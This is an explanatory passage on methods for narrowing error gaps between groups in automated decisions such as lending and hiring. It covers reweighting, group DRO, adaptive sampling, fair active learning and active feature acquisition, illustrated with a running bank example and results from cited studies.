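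Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example from Fairlearn, a popular software package that includes the reductions method, on the Adult income data. They allowed deeper decision trees than the original example so that the model could treat the groups differently. Equalizing true positive rates raised the rate for women and lowered it for men. They saw the same pattern when they reweighted records in a German credit dataset. The worse-off group gained in both tests, so these cases are milder than the bank's lottery. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite a more worrying study by Zietlow and others, in which most fairness methods for computer vision narrowed the gap by finding fewer true cases in every group. Those methods would look successful if only the size of the gap were reported.

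As an alternative, they propose a minimum rate for every group. For example, the bank could require a false negative rate of at most 10% in both groups. It would then have to approve 32 more of B's good borrowers, and probably some more defaulters, but the limit would give it no reason to turn away anyone in A. The reductions method can also enforce this limit, since it accepts any linear limit on such rates. Levelling down is therefore a good argument against requiring equality regardless of the harm, but a weaker one against constraints in general. The bank would still have to check the minimum rate on the same few people from group B.

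### Repeating, dropping and weighting records

Suppose the bank has 10,000 records from group A and 400 from group B. It can repeat each of B's records 25 times (oversampling), keep only 400 of A's (undersampling), or count each mistake about B 25 times (reweighting). All three give the groups equal influence on the model.

None of these methods adds information. Say 40 of the 400 people in B missed a payment in winter, and 8 of those 40 defaulted. The estimated default rate is 20%, with a standard error of 6 percentage points. After copying, the file has 1,000 such rows and 200 defaults. The estimate is still 20%, but a calculation that treats the copies as new people would put the standard error at 1.3 points. That is too low, because copying also repeats the sample's chance variation. If the bank had happened to lend to 40 other people and 12 had defaulted, the copied file would have 300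 defaults in 1,000 rows.

Resampling can still change which group's pattern the model follows. Suppose 500 people in group A also missed a winter payment, and 300 of them defaulted. A simple model that cannot tell the groups apart must approve or reject everyone with a missed winter payment:

| | Mistakes in A | Mistakes in B | Total | Total with B counted 25 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject them all | 200 | 32 | 232 | 1,000 |
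| Approve them all | 300 | 8 | 308 | 500 |

A model trained in the ordinary way rejects all of these applicants. Reweighting makes it approve them, which removes 24 mistakes in group B and adds 100 in group A. Whether that is worth it depends on what we consider fair, which can't be determined from the data. If the model also had data on which applicants did seasonal work, it might make the right decision for both groups without any weights. This may be why reweighting made so little difference in Blattner and Nelson's credit data.

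Undersampling also loses information about group A. In the earlier learning-curve example, A's error was 0.12 with 10,000 records and would be 0.20 with 400. If B's limit was the same as A's, B's error was already 0.20. Discarding 9,600 of A's records would therefore close the gap completely, but it would raise A's error without lowering B's.

### Training for the worst group

Fixed weights depend on how many records each group has. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, bases them on how badly the model is doing:

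minimize, over models, the largest group loss

As *AIA²* (2026) describes it, the algorithm works on small batches of records. It measures each group's loss in the batch, raises the weights of the groups with higher losses, and updates the model with the new weights. If group B's loss falls enough, the algorithm shifts weight to other groups. But if B's loss is high because its records are uninformative, it will stay high, and the algorithm will keep shifting weight from A to B.

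The method can fail with large neural networks. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* found that when a network fits its training data perfectly, the loss is close to zero in every group, so there is no worst group left to improve. The mistakes appear only on new cases. Group DRO worked once training included strong regularization, which discourages the network from fitting every detail, for example by stopping training early. Worst-group accuracy then rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks.

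Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, asked whether simple balancing would do as well. They used four datasets in which a misleading clue works for most cases but not for a minority. In CelebA, for instance, a model must recognize blond hair in 162,770 photographs of celebrities, of which only 1,387 show blond men. In Waterbirds, most birds appear against their natural background and a few do not. The other two datasets contain pairs of sentences (MultiNLI) and online comments (CivilComments). Worst-group accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

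| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Reweighting groups | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Undersampling groups | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO was clearly better only on MultiNLI, and undersampling was seven times faster. Of the three balancing methods, only undersampling performed nearly as well without strong regularization. Undersampling removes records that a network could otherwise memorize, whereas reweighting keeps them all in the training set.

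Idrissi and colleagues took these results as a reason to question the advice to "just collect more data". In Waterbirds, the smallest group had 56 images, so undersampling kept only 224 of 4,795, yet it still beat training on all of them. But the discarded images came from the larger groups, and training on them led the network to rely on the background. The network had also learned beforehand from a large collection of other photographs. The experiment is good evidence against collecting more of the same mixture, but it doesn't test what would happen with another 1,000 images from the smallest group.

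All the methods also relied on group labels in a separate set of records, which Idrissi and colleagues used to choose settings and decide when to stop training. When they made these choices by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 17 points for the four methods in the table. Such records may be scarcest for an under-measured group.

Later research has not settled on a best method. Several newer papers study last-layer retraining, which trains a network normally and then retrains only its final layer on balanced data. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) learned a separate weight for each record and beat last-layer retraining by an average of one percentage point in worst-group accuracy. It also reports outperforming group DRO with fewer group labels. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations,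 Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), however, group DRO generally did better than last-layer retraining, though it took longer to train. On one artificial dataset, the original model got nearly all of the minority cases wrong. Group DRO got about half of them right but was less accurate than the original model on the majority.

Details that sound minor can greatly affect how well these methods work. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found that the choice between dropping, repeating and weighting records dramatically changed worst-group accuracy in Waterbirds and CelebA, while average accuracy hardly moved. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025), resampling and group DRO lowered worst-group accuracy and widened the gap under some definitions of the groups. *Contextures* (2025) cites a large study in which reweighting did no better than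 properly tuned ordinary training on most real datasets.

Most of this evidence comes from image and text datasets that contain a misleading clue, which balancing can weaken. A bank that has little information about each person in group B faces a different problem, so there is little reason to expect gains of the same size.

### Can generated records replace collected ones?

Instead of copying B's 400 records, the bank could train a generative model on them and use it to produce 9,600 new ones. The new records would look more varied than copies. But if the generator is trained only on those 400 records, everything it produces comes from them, its built-in assumptions and random numbers. If the 400 happen to include too many defaulters, the artificial records will too. The built-in assumptions may still help, for example by smoothing out quirks in the data that a flexible model would otherwise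 memorize.

A generator trained on other data, such as millions of unlabelled medical images, may add new information about how a disease looks on skin types that are rare in a hospital's own files. But somebody had to collect those images, and the hospital would need real patients with those skin types to check that the generated images are right.

Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, tested artificial records made for another purpose, protecting privacy. They replaced whole datasets, including Adult and COMPAS, with artificial versions. The generators added random noise to limit any one person's influence on the output. Training on these versions could make models both less accurate and less fair, and fairness methods only partly repaired the damage. Post-processing tended to give the best balance of fairness and accuracy. Reweighting reduced the gaps between groups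 fairly reliably but often lowered accuracy. The reductions method kept accuracy close to that of an unconstrained model but reduced the gaps less.

These results are a reason not to treat artificial records as equivalent to real ones. They are weaker evidence about adding artificial records to a small group, because Angelozzi and Arcolezi replaced everyone's records and the privacy noise may have caused much of the harm.

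### The case for using existing records

Constraints often reduce accuracy only slightly, although the loss of accuracy was Chen and colleagues' main objection to them. Agarwal and colleagues compared their reductions method with reweighting, post-processing and the relabelling of borderline training records. They used Adult, COMPAS, a Dutch census of 60,420 people, and records of 20,649 law students, for whom the task was to predict who would pass the bar exam. Almost every method greatly reduced or removed the gaps on new records with little effect on overall error. The main exception was the Dutch census, where error rose the most in relative terms. Post-processing brought the gaps closest to zero but sometimes caused more errors than the reductions method for a similar gap. Reweighting often left a substantial gap.

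This is evidence that a constraint need not reduce accuracy much, at least when there are thousands of records to train and test on. But a small rise in overall error can hide a larger rise in a small group. If a constraint caused 12 more mistakes about the bank's 200 applicants from group B, B's error rate would rise by 6 percentage points, while the error rate for all 1,200 applicants would rise by only 1.

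Constraints and post-processing are also cheap and quick, and they need no new participants. For post-processing, the bank needs only scores, outcomes and group membership, so an outside body could work out the cutoffs without seeing anyone's file. New loan records take much longer to collect. The credit data that Hardt and colleagues used counted defaults over the following 18 to 24 months, so a bank that began lending to more of group B today would wait about that long for comparable outcomes. It could lower B's cutoff now, and the extra loans would eventually provide some of the missing records.

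## How can an algorithm choose whose data to collect next?

A bank that can afford 1,000 more loan records has to decide whose to buy. In several methods, the bank buys a few records, retrains the model, measures how well it predicts for each group, and uses the results to decide whose records to buy next. Buying the same number from every group would spend money on groups the model already predicts well, while buying in proportion to current customers would keep small groups a small share of the data.

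An algorithm using adaptive sampling chooses a group, and the bank takes whichever member comes next, while one using active learning chooses particular people. The bank already has information about these people but would have to pay to find out their outcomes.

### Drawing from the worst group

Shekhar, Fields and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification*, ask what mix of groups a training set of fixed size should have. Let π be the list of each group's share of the records, and let f(π) be the best model for that mix. They want to

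minimize, over mixes π, the largest error that f(π) makes in any group

This is the same worst-group target as in group DRO, but the bank pursues it by changing which data it collects. The best mix of groups is often uneven. In one artificial example with two groups, the group that was easier to predict made up only about 23% of the records in the best mix.

The bank does not know the best mix in advance. It can approach it by repeatedly drawing from the group with the highest measured error, but a small group's measured error may be far from the truth. A group that happens to look fine on its first 25 records might never get any more. Shekhar and colleagues therefore add an exploration bonus for groups with few records. In the simpler of their two versions, each group's score is

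score = measured error + c/√N

where N is the number of records drawn from the group so far and c sets the size of the bonus. Every draw yields two records, one to train on and one to measure the error with.

Suppose the bank has a third group, C. The bank starts with 400 training records from A, 100 from B and 25 from C, plus the same number from each group for measuring errors. It sets c to 1. In each round, it buys 75 records for training and 75 for measuring errors, all from the group with the highest score.

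| Round | Group A | Group B | Group C | Buy from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17 | 0.26 + 0.10 = 0.36 | 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40 | C |
| 2 | 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17 | 0.26 + 0.10 = 0.36 | 0.32 + 0.10 = 0.42 | C |
| 3 | 0.13 + 0.05 = 0.18 | 0.27 + 0.10 = 0.37 | 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.32 | B |

At first the model is wrong about 5 of the 25 people in C, or 20%, so its error looks lower for C than for B. That was partly luck. When the model is tested on 75 more people from C, it is wrong about 32 of the 100. Another round of training data brings C's error down to 24% and its bonus shrinks, so the bank buys from B next. Without the bonus, the bank would have bought from B in the first round. If B's error had then stayed above 20%, the bank might never have gone back to C.

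The more elaborate version uses a larger bonus and also sets a minimum number of records for each group. After t rounds, it draws from any group with fewer than t^ξ records, where ξ is a number between 0 and 1. With ξ = 0.5, for example, the minimum after 400 rounds is 20 records. Shekhar and colleagues prove that, once the budget is large enough, the gap between the model's worst-group error and the lowest achievable shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of records. They also prove that no sampling rule can improve on this rate in general.

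The proof assumes that more records from a group always lower that group's error. It also assumes that the best model for any one group does better on that group than on the others, which can fail if one group is much easier to predict. When both assumptions hold, the best mix gives every group the same error.

Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, propose a simpler rule:

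1. Find the group with the highest loss on a fixed comparison set.
2. Draw one new record from that group.
3. Adjust the model slightly to fit it, and go back to the first step.

The final model is the average of the models from every step. For simple models such as logistic regression, the worst group's expected loss provably comes within a certain distance of the lowest possible. One part of that distance shrinks with the square root of the number of steps. The other depends on the comparison set, particularly its smallest group, and drawing more training records does not reduce it. If the comparison set holds only 25 people from C, the bank needs to add more of them to that set before it can rely on the rule.

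### How much does adaptive sampling help?

Shekhar and colleagues tested their method on the Adult income data, with four groups defined by sex and by whether a person was white. Every sampling method ended at about 80.5% accuracy for white men, the group with the least accurate predictions. A logistic regression can do little better even if it only has to predict white men's incomes, so no choice of records could have raised the figure much. Adaptive sampling reached that accuracy with fewer records than drawing equally from each group, but it did about as well as drawing records at random, because white men already made up 63% of the data.

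Adaptive sampling helped more when the worst-off group was also small. In a collection of face photographs, a model that predicted a person's sex was least accurate for Asian people, who made up 14% of the photographs. Adaptive sampling gave clearly better accuracy for the worst-off group than sampling equally from each group or sampling at random.

On artificial data, the rule without exploration often got stuck on the wrong mix. Shekhar and colleagues also tested an early version of Abernethy and colleagues' rule that occasionally explores at random. After tuning, it did about as well as Shekhar and colleagues' own rule, so exploring at all seems to matter more than how the rule explores.

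Abernethy and colleagues used 101,766 hospital records to predict which patients would be readmitted, and grouped the patients by age. They started with 2,000 training records and added 32 at a time. Errors for the two oldest groups were lower than with ordinary training. The results were close to those of Diana and colleagues' method, which reweights a fixed training set.

That similarity makes sense because both methods had access to the same training records, so drawing from the worst group amounted to resampling. Shekhar and colleagues also simulated collection with existing datasets. Such tests can show which records are worth having first, but not whether a bank could find new ones.

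Like group DRO, both rules can keep focusing on a group whose accuracy has stopped improving, and the bank then pays for records that don't help. Abernethy and colleagues suggest sometimes drawing from the whole population instead. Shekhar and colleagues add to the score a term that favours groups whose accuracy has been rising. In an artificial example where one group's accuracy soon reached its limit, the added term raised the other group's accuracy by 4 percentage points and left worst-group accuracy about the same.

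### Choosing people from a pool

The bank may have 3,000 old applications from people whose repayment history it could trace, at a price. Anahideh, Asudeh and Thirumuruganathan (2021), in *Fair Active Learning*, give each of these people a score:

score = α × uncertainty + (1 − α) × expected reduction in unfairness

Uncertainty is highest for someone the model gives a 50% chance of repaying. α sets how much weight accuracy gets relative to fairness.

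To work out the second part of the score, the bank considers both possible outcomes. Suppose the current gap is 0.20 and the model gives an applicant a 60% chance of having repaid. Retraining the model as if she had repaid gives a gap of 0.17, and retraining it as if she had defaulted gives 0.21. The expected gap is 0.6 × 0.17 + 0.4 × 0.21 = 0.186, so her label should reduce the gap by 0.014. The bank repeats this for everyone in the pool, puts the two parts of the score on the same scale, and buys the label of the person with the highest total.

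With 3,000 people and two outcomes each, the bank would train 6,000 models to choose a single label. A version that needs less computation calculates the effect on fairness only for a shortlist of the people the model is least certain about. Another version also adds a second copy of a record if its true label turns out to reduce unfairness.

Anahideh and colleagues tested these methods on COMPAS (5,875 black and white defendants) and Adult (45,222 people, grouped by sex). They started with six labels, collected up to 200, and repeated the test on 30 random splits of the data. For comparison, they chose people at random or by uncertainty alone, then trained either an ordinary logistic regression or one with a fairness constraint. The constraint barely improved fairness, while fair active learning with α at 0.6 made the model considerably fairer at similar accuracy.

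This is a weak test of constraints because there were at most 200 labels. Also, the main measure was demographic parity, so the results are mostly about who gets approved and less about errors. To target equalized odds, the bank would first have to pay for a random sample of labels, since it can't measure error rates without outcomes. Anahideh and colleagues also targeted equalized odds, and report that this was fairer than ordinary active learning. But the version that copied records did best overall, so some of the benefit came from oversampling rather than from choosing whom to label.

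### Labelling by trial and error

Tae, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *FALCON* that fair active learning hardly helped in their tests. They attribute this to the method training on every label it buys. If the model rejects too many good borrowers in group B, the records most likely to fix this come from people in B who repaid. The bank cannot identify these people until it has paid for their labels, and adding people in B who defaulted may make the problem worse.

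Their method, Falcon, therefore labels people in B but trains only on those who turn out to have repaid. It sets the others aside in case they become useful later. If the largest gap changes during labelling, Falcon changes the kind of record it looks for.

Falcon also has to choose which people in B to try. Someone with a predicted 70% chance of repaying will probably have the label the bank wants, but the model will learn little because it already predicts that label. The model would learn more from someone with a predicted 30% chance, but that person is more likely to have defaulted. Falcon has five policies, which pick people whose predicted chance is closest to 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 70%.

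The algorithm chooses among the policies with a multi-armed bandit method, named after the problem of a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. It tries the policies, measures how much each improves fairness on a validation set (labelled records kept out of training), and uses the successful ones more often. It never drops a policy, since the best one can change as labels accumulate. It can also use part of the budget for ordinary active learning to protect accuracy.

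Tae and colleagues used COMPAS and three datasets from US census surveys, on commuting time, employment and income. They scored each model for equal opportunity, with 1 meaning perfectly fair. These are the best scores each method reached:

| Dataset | Groups | Labels bought | Before | Fair active learning | Falcon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commuting | Sex | 4,000 | 0.182 | 0.132 | 0.616 |
| Employment | Disability | 4,000 | 0.165 | 0.192 | 0.901 |
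| Income | Race | 4,000 | 0.402 | 0.453 | 0.834 |
| COMPAS | Sex | 200 | 0.372 | 0.403 | 0.924 |

Falcon did far better, but accuracy fell by as much as 12 percentage points. Nearly all of the improvement came from setting records aside. On the commuting data, the score was 0.123 without this step, 0.591 with it, and 0.616 after adding the bandit method. When Tae and colleagues added the same step to fair active learning, its score on the employment data rose from 0.192 to 0.727.

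Setting records aside is expensive. In one test of a simpler version, which aimed for demographic parity, the bank would have bought 4,000 labels and trained on only about 1,100 of them. Setting records aside also makes the training data unrepresentative on purpose. If 80 of 100 people labelled in group B repaid and the bank trains only on those 80, everyone in B appears to repay in the new records. The model will approve more good borrowers from B, but probably more defaulters too, and its scores for B are likely to be too high.

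Falcon is therefore partly a form of resampling. Tae and colleagues compared it with baselines including random labelling and ordinary active learning, but not with a fairness constraint. The bank also can't tell from this comparison whether it could do as well by labelling 4,000 people at random, training on all of them, and giving B's good borrowers more weight.

### Choosing records without knowing anyone's group

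All of these methods choose records using each person's group, which the bank may not know. The method in *Fairness Without Harm* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) needs this information only for the people in a small validation set.

Training on a record changes the model's parameters a little. From the validation set, the bank can calculate which changes would reduce errors and which would reduce the gap. A new record is worth having if it would push the parameters in a direction that does both. For the gap, the estimated effect of one record is

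change in gap ≈ −η × (gradient of the record's loss · gradient of the gap)

A gradient lists how fast a quantity rises as each parameter increases, and η is the size of the training step. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If the gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive and the gap should shrink. The calculation for errors is the same, with the validation loss in place of the gap.

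A record's loss depends on its label, which the bank has not yet bought. The method therefore assigns each record a provisional label and ranks the records, and the bank buys true labels for the most promising ones. The method then repeats the calculation with the true labels and keeps only the records that still help. The bank buys more labels until enough records have been kept, so it may again pay for labels it never trains on. The method also rejects an updated model if accuracy on the validation set drops too far.

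Pang and colleagues tested the method by adding 256 records per round on CelebA, 1,024 on Adult and 128 on COMPAS, usually for 10 to 20 rounds. The table compares the method with adding random records. The gap is the difference in equal opportunity, in percentage points.

| Dataset and groups | Accuracy, random | Gap, random | Accuracy, chosen | Gap, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (is the person young?), sex | 69.8% | 7.5 | 77.3% | 4.1 |
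| Adult, age | 75.8% | 12.7 | 75.7% | 11.3 |
| COMPAS, race | 68.6% | 25.3 | 69.4% | 24.1 |

The gap shrank noticeably on the photographs. On Adult and COMPAS, the differences are too small to mean much, because each result is an average of three runs that varied by about as much or more.

Pang and colleagues also tested an alternative that added random records, then trained the model further on the validation set with a penalty for unfairness, a softer form of fairness constraint. On Adult, the penalty worked better, cutting the gap in approval rates to 16.1 points, compared with 21.4 for the chosen records, at about the same accuracy. On COMPAS, it cut that gap to 13.6 points, compared with 29.9 for the chosen records, but accuracy fell to 60.4%, compared with 69.0%. On CelebA, where the task was to predict which faces people had labelled attractive, the penalty left an equal opportunity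 gap of 36.6 points, compared with 14.8 for the chosen records.

On COMPAS, Pang and colleagues cut the validation set, which is meant to guide the choice of records, from 247 people to about 12, and the gaps between groups hardly changed. They take this as a sign that the method is robust. But 12 people are too few to give a useful estimate of a gap between two groups, so the result is hard to explain if the validation set is guiding the choice. The choice of records may have made little difference on COMPAS even with the full set.

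### What the bank needs before it can start

Adaptive sampling requires a source of new records for every group. In Shekhar and colleagues' formal model, the bank can draw a random member of any group at any time. Real sources rarely allow this. The people in B who are easiest to reach may be unlike the rest, and the price of a record may differ between groups. The pool methods avoid the problem of reaching people only if the pool contains enough people from B.

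The methods also assume that the recorded outcomes are correct. Abernethy and colleagues warn that if those outcomes are biased, a model trained this way can reproduce the bias.

Finally, the bank has to identify the worst group from few cases, and the more groups it has, the more likely it is to be misled by chance. Suppose the model is wrong about 20% of people in each of ten groups, and the bank checks 25 people from each. There is about a two-in-three chance that at least one group's error will look like 32% or more. Adaptive sampling corrects this mistake over time, because drawing from the group also provides more people to measure the error on, but the correction uses up some of the budget. A method with a fixed comparison set can't correct the mistake and will keep favouring the group that looked worst by chance.

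### When only accepted people have outcomes

A hospital can look up what happened to any past patient, but a bank can learn whether an applicant repays only by lending to them.

This makes some mistakes permanent. Suppose the bank approves anyone with an estimated chance of repayment of at least 80%. It has lent to 20 seasonal workers in group B, of whom 15 repaid, so it estimates their chance at 75% and rejects all the others. If 85% of them would repay, the bank will never find out. An overestimate corrects itself. If 18 of the 20 had repaid when the true rate was 70%, the bank would have kept lending and soon seen the defaults.

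An exploration bonus helps here too. The bank could add one standard error to its estimate, which for 15 out of 20 is about 10 percentage points. Seasonal workers would then score 85% and get loans. Suppose the bank lends to 100 more of them:

| Of the 100, repaid | Repaid in total | Estimate | Bonus | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 100 of 120 | 83% | 3 points | 87% | Keep lending |
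| 72 | 87 of 120 | 73% | 4 points | 77% | Stop lending |

In the first case, the workers now qualify even without the bonus. In the second, the bank has confirmed that its original cutoff excludes them, but only after 28 defaults that hurt the borrowers as well as the bank.

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) studies the same problem in hiring, where a firm learns about applicants only if it interviews them. It uses past applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science to compare the recruiters' choices of whom to interview with those of two models. Both models predicted whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed, and both learned from the outcomes of their choices as they went. One model chose the applicants with the best predictions. The other also gave applicants a bonus for uncertainty, which an earlier version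 of the paper (2024) describes as added to their expected quality.

| | Recruiters | Ordinary model | Model with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Share of those selected who would be hired | 10% | 32% | 27% |

The ordinary model picked the most people who would be hired, but it more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic applicants. The model with the bonus more than doubled that share. Per 1,000 interviews, it led to about 50 fewer hires than the ordinary model and 170 more than the recruiters.

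According to MIT Sloan, MIT's business school, the bonus tended to be larger for people with unusual college majors, locations or work histories. It did not depend on any diversity target. Even when Li and colleagues hid race, ethnicity and gender from the model, it selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters had. It also chose better candidates than an ordinary model with quotas for each group.

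The hiring rates are estimates, because the models would have interviewed many people the company had turned away. Li and colleagues inferred their chances of being hired from similar applicants who did get an interview. This works only if recruiters did not base their choices on information missing from the data. Li and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable, since recruiters saw much the same résumé information as the data contained and never met the applicants before deciding.

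Another check does not rely on this assumption. The company assigned applicants at random to recruiters, some stricter than others, so whether a borderline applicant got an interview depended partly on the recruiter. Among borderline applicants, those the bonus model scored highly were more likely to be hired, and more likely to be Black or Hispanic.

The missing outcomes also meant that the models learned less than they would have in real use, because they could update only on people they selected whom the company had also interviewed. The models predicted the company's own hiring decisions, which may not match how well someone would do the job. For the small subset of hires with performance ratings, the models' scores matched ratings and promotions more closely than did the scores of a model trained to imitate the recruiters.

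These results are good evidence that exploration changes who gets a chance, and that it can do so without much loss to the firm. They are less direct evidence about error gaps, because Li and colleagues' main results are about who was selected and hired.

A bonus based on the number of records also shrinks as more accumulate. If the bank lends to 2,000 seasonal workers and 75% repay, the bonus is only about 1 point, and the bank will reject everyone else whose file looks the same. Three-quarters of those people would have repaid, but the bank can identify them only by learning more about each person.

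## How can a decision-maker learn more about the people it knows least about?

To tell which seasonal workers will repay, the bank could, for example, check whether they pay their rent on time. Each new fact costs money, and the bank doesn't need it for everyone. Someone with twelve years of clean credit history will probably get a loan whatever their landlord reports.

In active feature acquisition, a decision-maker chooses which further facts to gather about each person before deciding. Doctors often do this, taking a patient's temperature first and ordering blood tests only if the diagnosis is still unclear. Unlike in active learning, the model usually stays fixed, and the decision-maker gathers more facts about the next applicant.

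### Spending more on one group

Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues (2018), in *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, proposed using this freedom to close error gaps. In the simpler of their two methods, each group has its own information budget, the number of facts the bank obtains about each member.

Suppose the bank has 1,000 applicants from A and 200 from B, and can afford 12,000 facts in total:

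| | Facts per person in A | Facts per person in B | Mistakes in A | Mistakes in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal budgets | 10 | 10 | 120 (12%) | 60 (30%) |
| Group budgets | 8 | 20 | 130 (13%) | 40 (20%) |

Because A is five times as large as B, the bank can buy two fewer facts about each member of A and afford ten more about each member of B. In this example, the gap falls from 18 points to 7 and the bank makes 10 fewer mistakes overall. If the bank used post-processing lotteries instead, it would pay for facts about people in A and then ignore them for some of those people.

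Noriega-Campero and colleagues compared the two approaches on four datasets:

| Dataset | Size | What the model predicts | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican household survey, 2016 | 70,305 households | Whether a household is poor | Urban and rural, younger and older families |
| Adult | About 49,000 people | Income above $50,000 | White and non-white |
| German credit | 1,000 people | Whether a person is creditworthy | Below and above average age |
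| Heart health | 906 people | Whether a person has a heart condition | Below and above average age |

Every method had the same limit on the average number of facts per person. On the Mexican and Adult data, the researchers looked for calibrated models with equal false negative rates. Group budgets gave both groups substantially lower false negative and false positive rates than a lottery did. On the Mexican, German and heart data, the researchers looked for models with equalized odds, and group budgets again gave fewer errors than a lottery for most trade-offs between false negatives and false positives.

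The equalized odds test excludes the Adult dataset because no combination of budgets and cutoffs gave white and non-white people the same false positive and false negative rates. Unlike group budgets, a lottery can always achieve equalized odds, though it may have to make one group's decisions worse to do so.

The comparison also favours group budgets because information was scarce. If the bank could collect every available fact about everyone, it would have nothing more to collect about B. It could then close the gap only by using fewer facts about A, which is another form of levelling down. The evidence is strongest for the Mexican survey, whose test set had about 14,000 households. The German test set had 200 people, perhaps 24 of whom were uncreditworthy members of the smaller age group, so one person could change that group's false positive rate by about 4 points.

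### Buying facts until the answer is clear

Group budgets treat everyone in B alike, though some of its members have long credit histories. A lender that asked one ethnic group for more documents than another could also run into legal trouble. Noriega-Campero and colleagues' other method sets a budget for each person instead:

1. Estimate the applicant's chance of repaying from the facts already on file.
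2. Approve the applicant if the estimate is above an upper threshold, and reject them if it is below a lower one.
3. Otherwise, buy another fact and estimate again.
4. If the facts run out or stop making the estimate more certain, decide by an ordinary cutoff.

With thresholds of 10% and 90% and an ordinary cutoff of 80%, three applicants might fare as follows:

| Applicant | File only | With rent history | With bank deposits | Decision |
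|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long credit history | 94% | not needed | not needed | Approve |
| One credit card | 70% | 82% | 93% | Approve |
| One credit card | 70% | 55% | 60% | Reject, by the ordinary cutoff |

To make predictions from incomplete files, Noriega-Campero and colleagues used a random forest. When a tree splits on a fact the bank has not bought, the forest follows both branches and averages the results. The bank can buy facts in a fixed order of importance, or choose for each person the fact expected to change the estimate most.

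Individual budgets tended to beat group budgets in the equalized odds tests, because they spend nothing on people whose cases are already clear.

Bakker, Tu and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Reasonable Doubt*, worked out where to put the thresholds. They argue that the decision-maker should bear the burden of uncertainty, as the prosecution does in a criminal trial. The bank should therefore keep collecting facts until every applicant faces the same expected error, a standard they call individual error parity.

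They measure error as the distance between a person's score and the outcome, counting repayment as 1 and default as 0. Someone with a score of p repays with probability p, which gives an error of 1 − p, and defaults with probability 1 − p, which gives an error of p. The expected error is therefore

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

For a score of 90%, this is 0.18. To give everyone an expected error of β, the bank stops at

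p = ½ ± ½√(1 − 2β)

With β = 0.18, the thresholds are 10% and 90%. If every applicant stops exactly at one of them, every group, including those nobody thought to check, has the same overall error.

Equal overall error does not imply equal false negative rates, though. Suppose 80% of group A and 60% of group B would repay. Measured by the same distance, the error rates at these thresholds are:

| | Group A | Group B |
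|---|---|---|
| Overall error | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Error for people who would repay | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Error for people who would default | 0.45 | 0.23 |

The bank would need thresholds of about 7% and 93% for B to bring B's error for good borrowers down to A's. It would also have to know everyone's group. Bakker and colleagues acknowledge that people may see different standards of certainty as unfair.

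They tested the thresholds on Adult and on the Mexican survey. With all 99 facts they used about each Mexican household, the model was right about 76.9% of urban households and 74.0% of rural ones. With the thresholds, the method collected more facts about rural households, even though it didn't use information about which households were rural. At the same accuracy, the gaps between groups and between individuals were smaller than when it collected the same number of facts about every household.

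The method worked best with a lenient error target. With a stricter one, more households ran out of useful facts before reaching it, and gaps reappeared. Bakker and colleagues advise against setting the target too low. A decision-maker that does so anyway should hold off on deciding about the households that miss it, and check whether it is measuring the right variables. Bakker and colleagues also point out that the creators of these datasets chose facts that are informative about most people. A bank buying facts one person at a time could include some that are informative about only a few, such as a seasonal worker's record of being rehired each year.

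Bakker and colleagues see an advantage in collecting more facts about each applicant over gathering more training records, which can narrow the gap between groups but does not guarantee anything for an individual. Their method's guarantee for individuals, however, depends on the scores being calibrated. If the bank has few records from B, applicants from B who score 90% may have only a 75% chance of repaying, and the bank will stop collecting facts about them too early. The bank therefore needs enough records from B to tell which applicants it is unsure about.

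A rule that requires more information may also help when people make the decisions. *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions* (2025) reports an experiment in which evaluators judged whether candidates were good enough, and some candidates came from groups with lower average ability. Evaluators who had to obtain information about each individual, and who saw no differences between groups, recognised talented candidates from the weaker groups 16 percentage points more often than evaluators who could rely on group averages and did see such differences. The requirement may account for only part of this improvement, because the evaluators also differed in whether they saw group differences.

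### Learning which facts are worth buying

To learn how well rent history predicts whether an applicant will repay, the bank needs records of both rent history and repayment for past borrowers. Noriega-Campero et al. and Bakker et al. both trained models on complete records and simulated collecting information by hiding facts and revealing them one at a time. A bank that has never collected rent histories would first have to obtain them for a sample of its borrowers.

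Incomplete records can also mislead a model. If doctors order a blood test mainly for patients who already look ill, the model may learn that having had the test predicts death, whatever the result. It will then recommend tests that add no useful information. *Deconfounded Bellman Planning for Budgeted Active Feature Acquisition* (Wang, 2026) proposes a method designed to credit the measurement itself rather than the decision to order it. A bank would have the same problem if its loan officers had asked for rent histories only when an application worried them.

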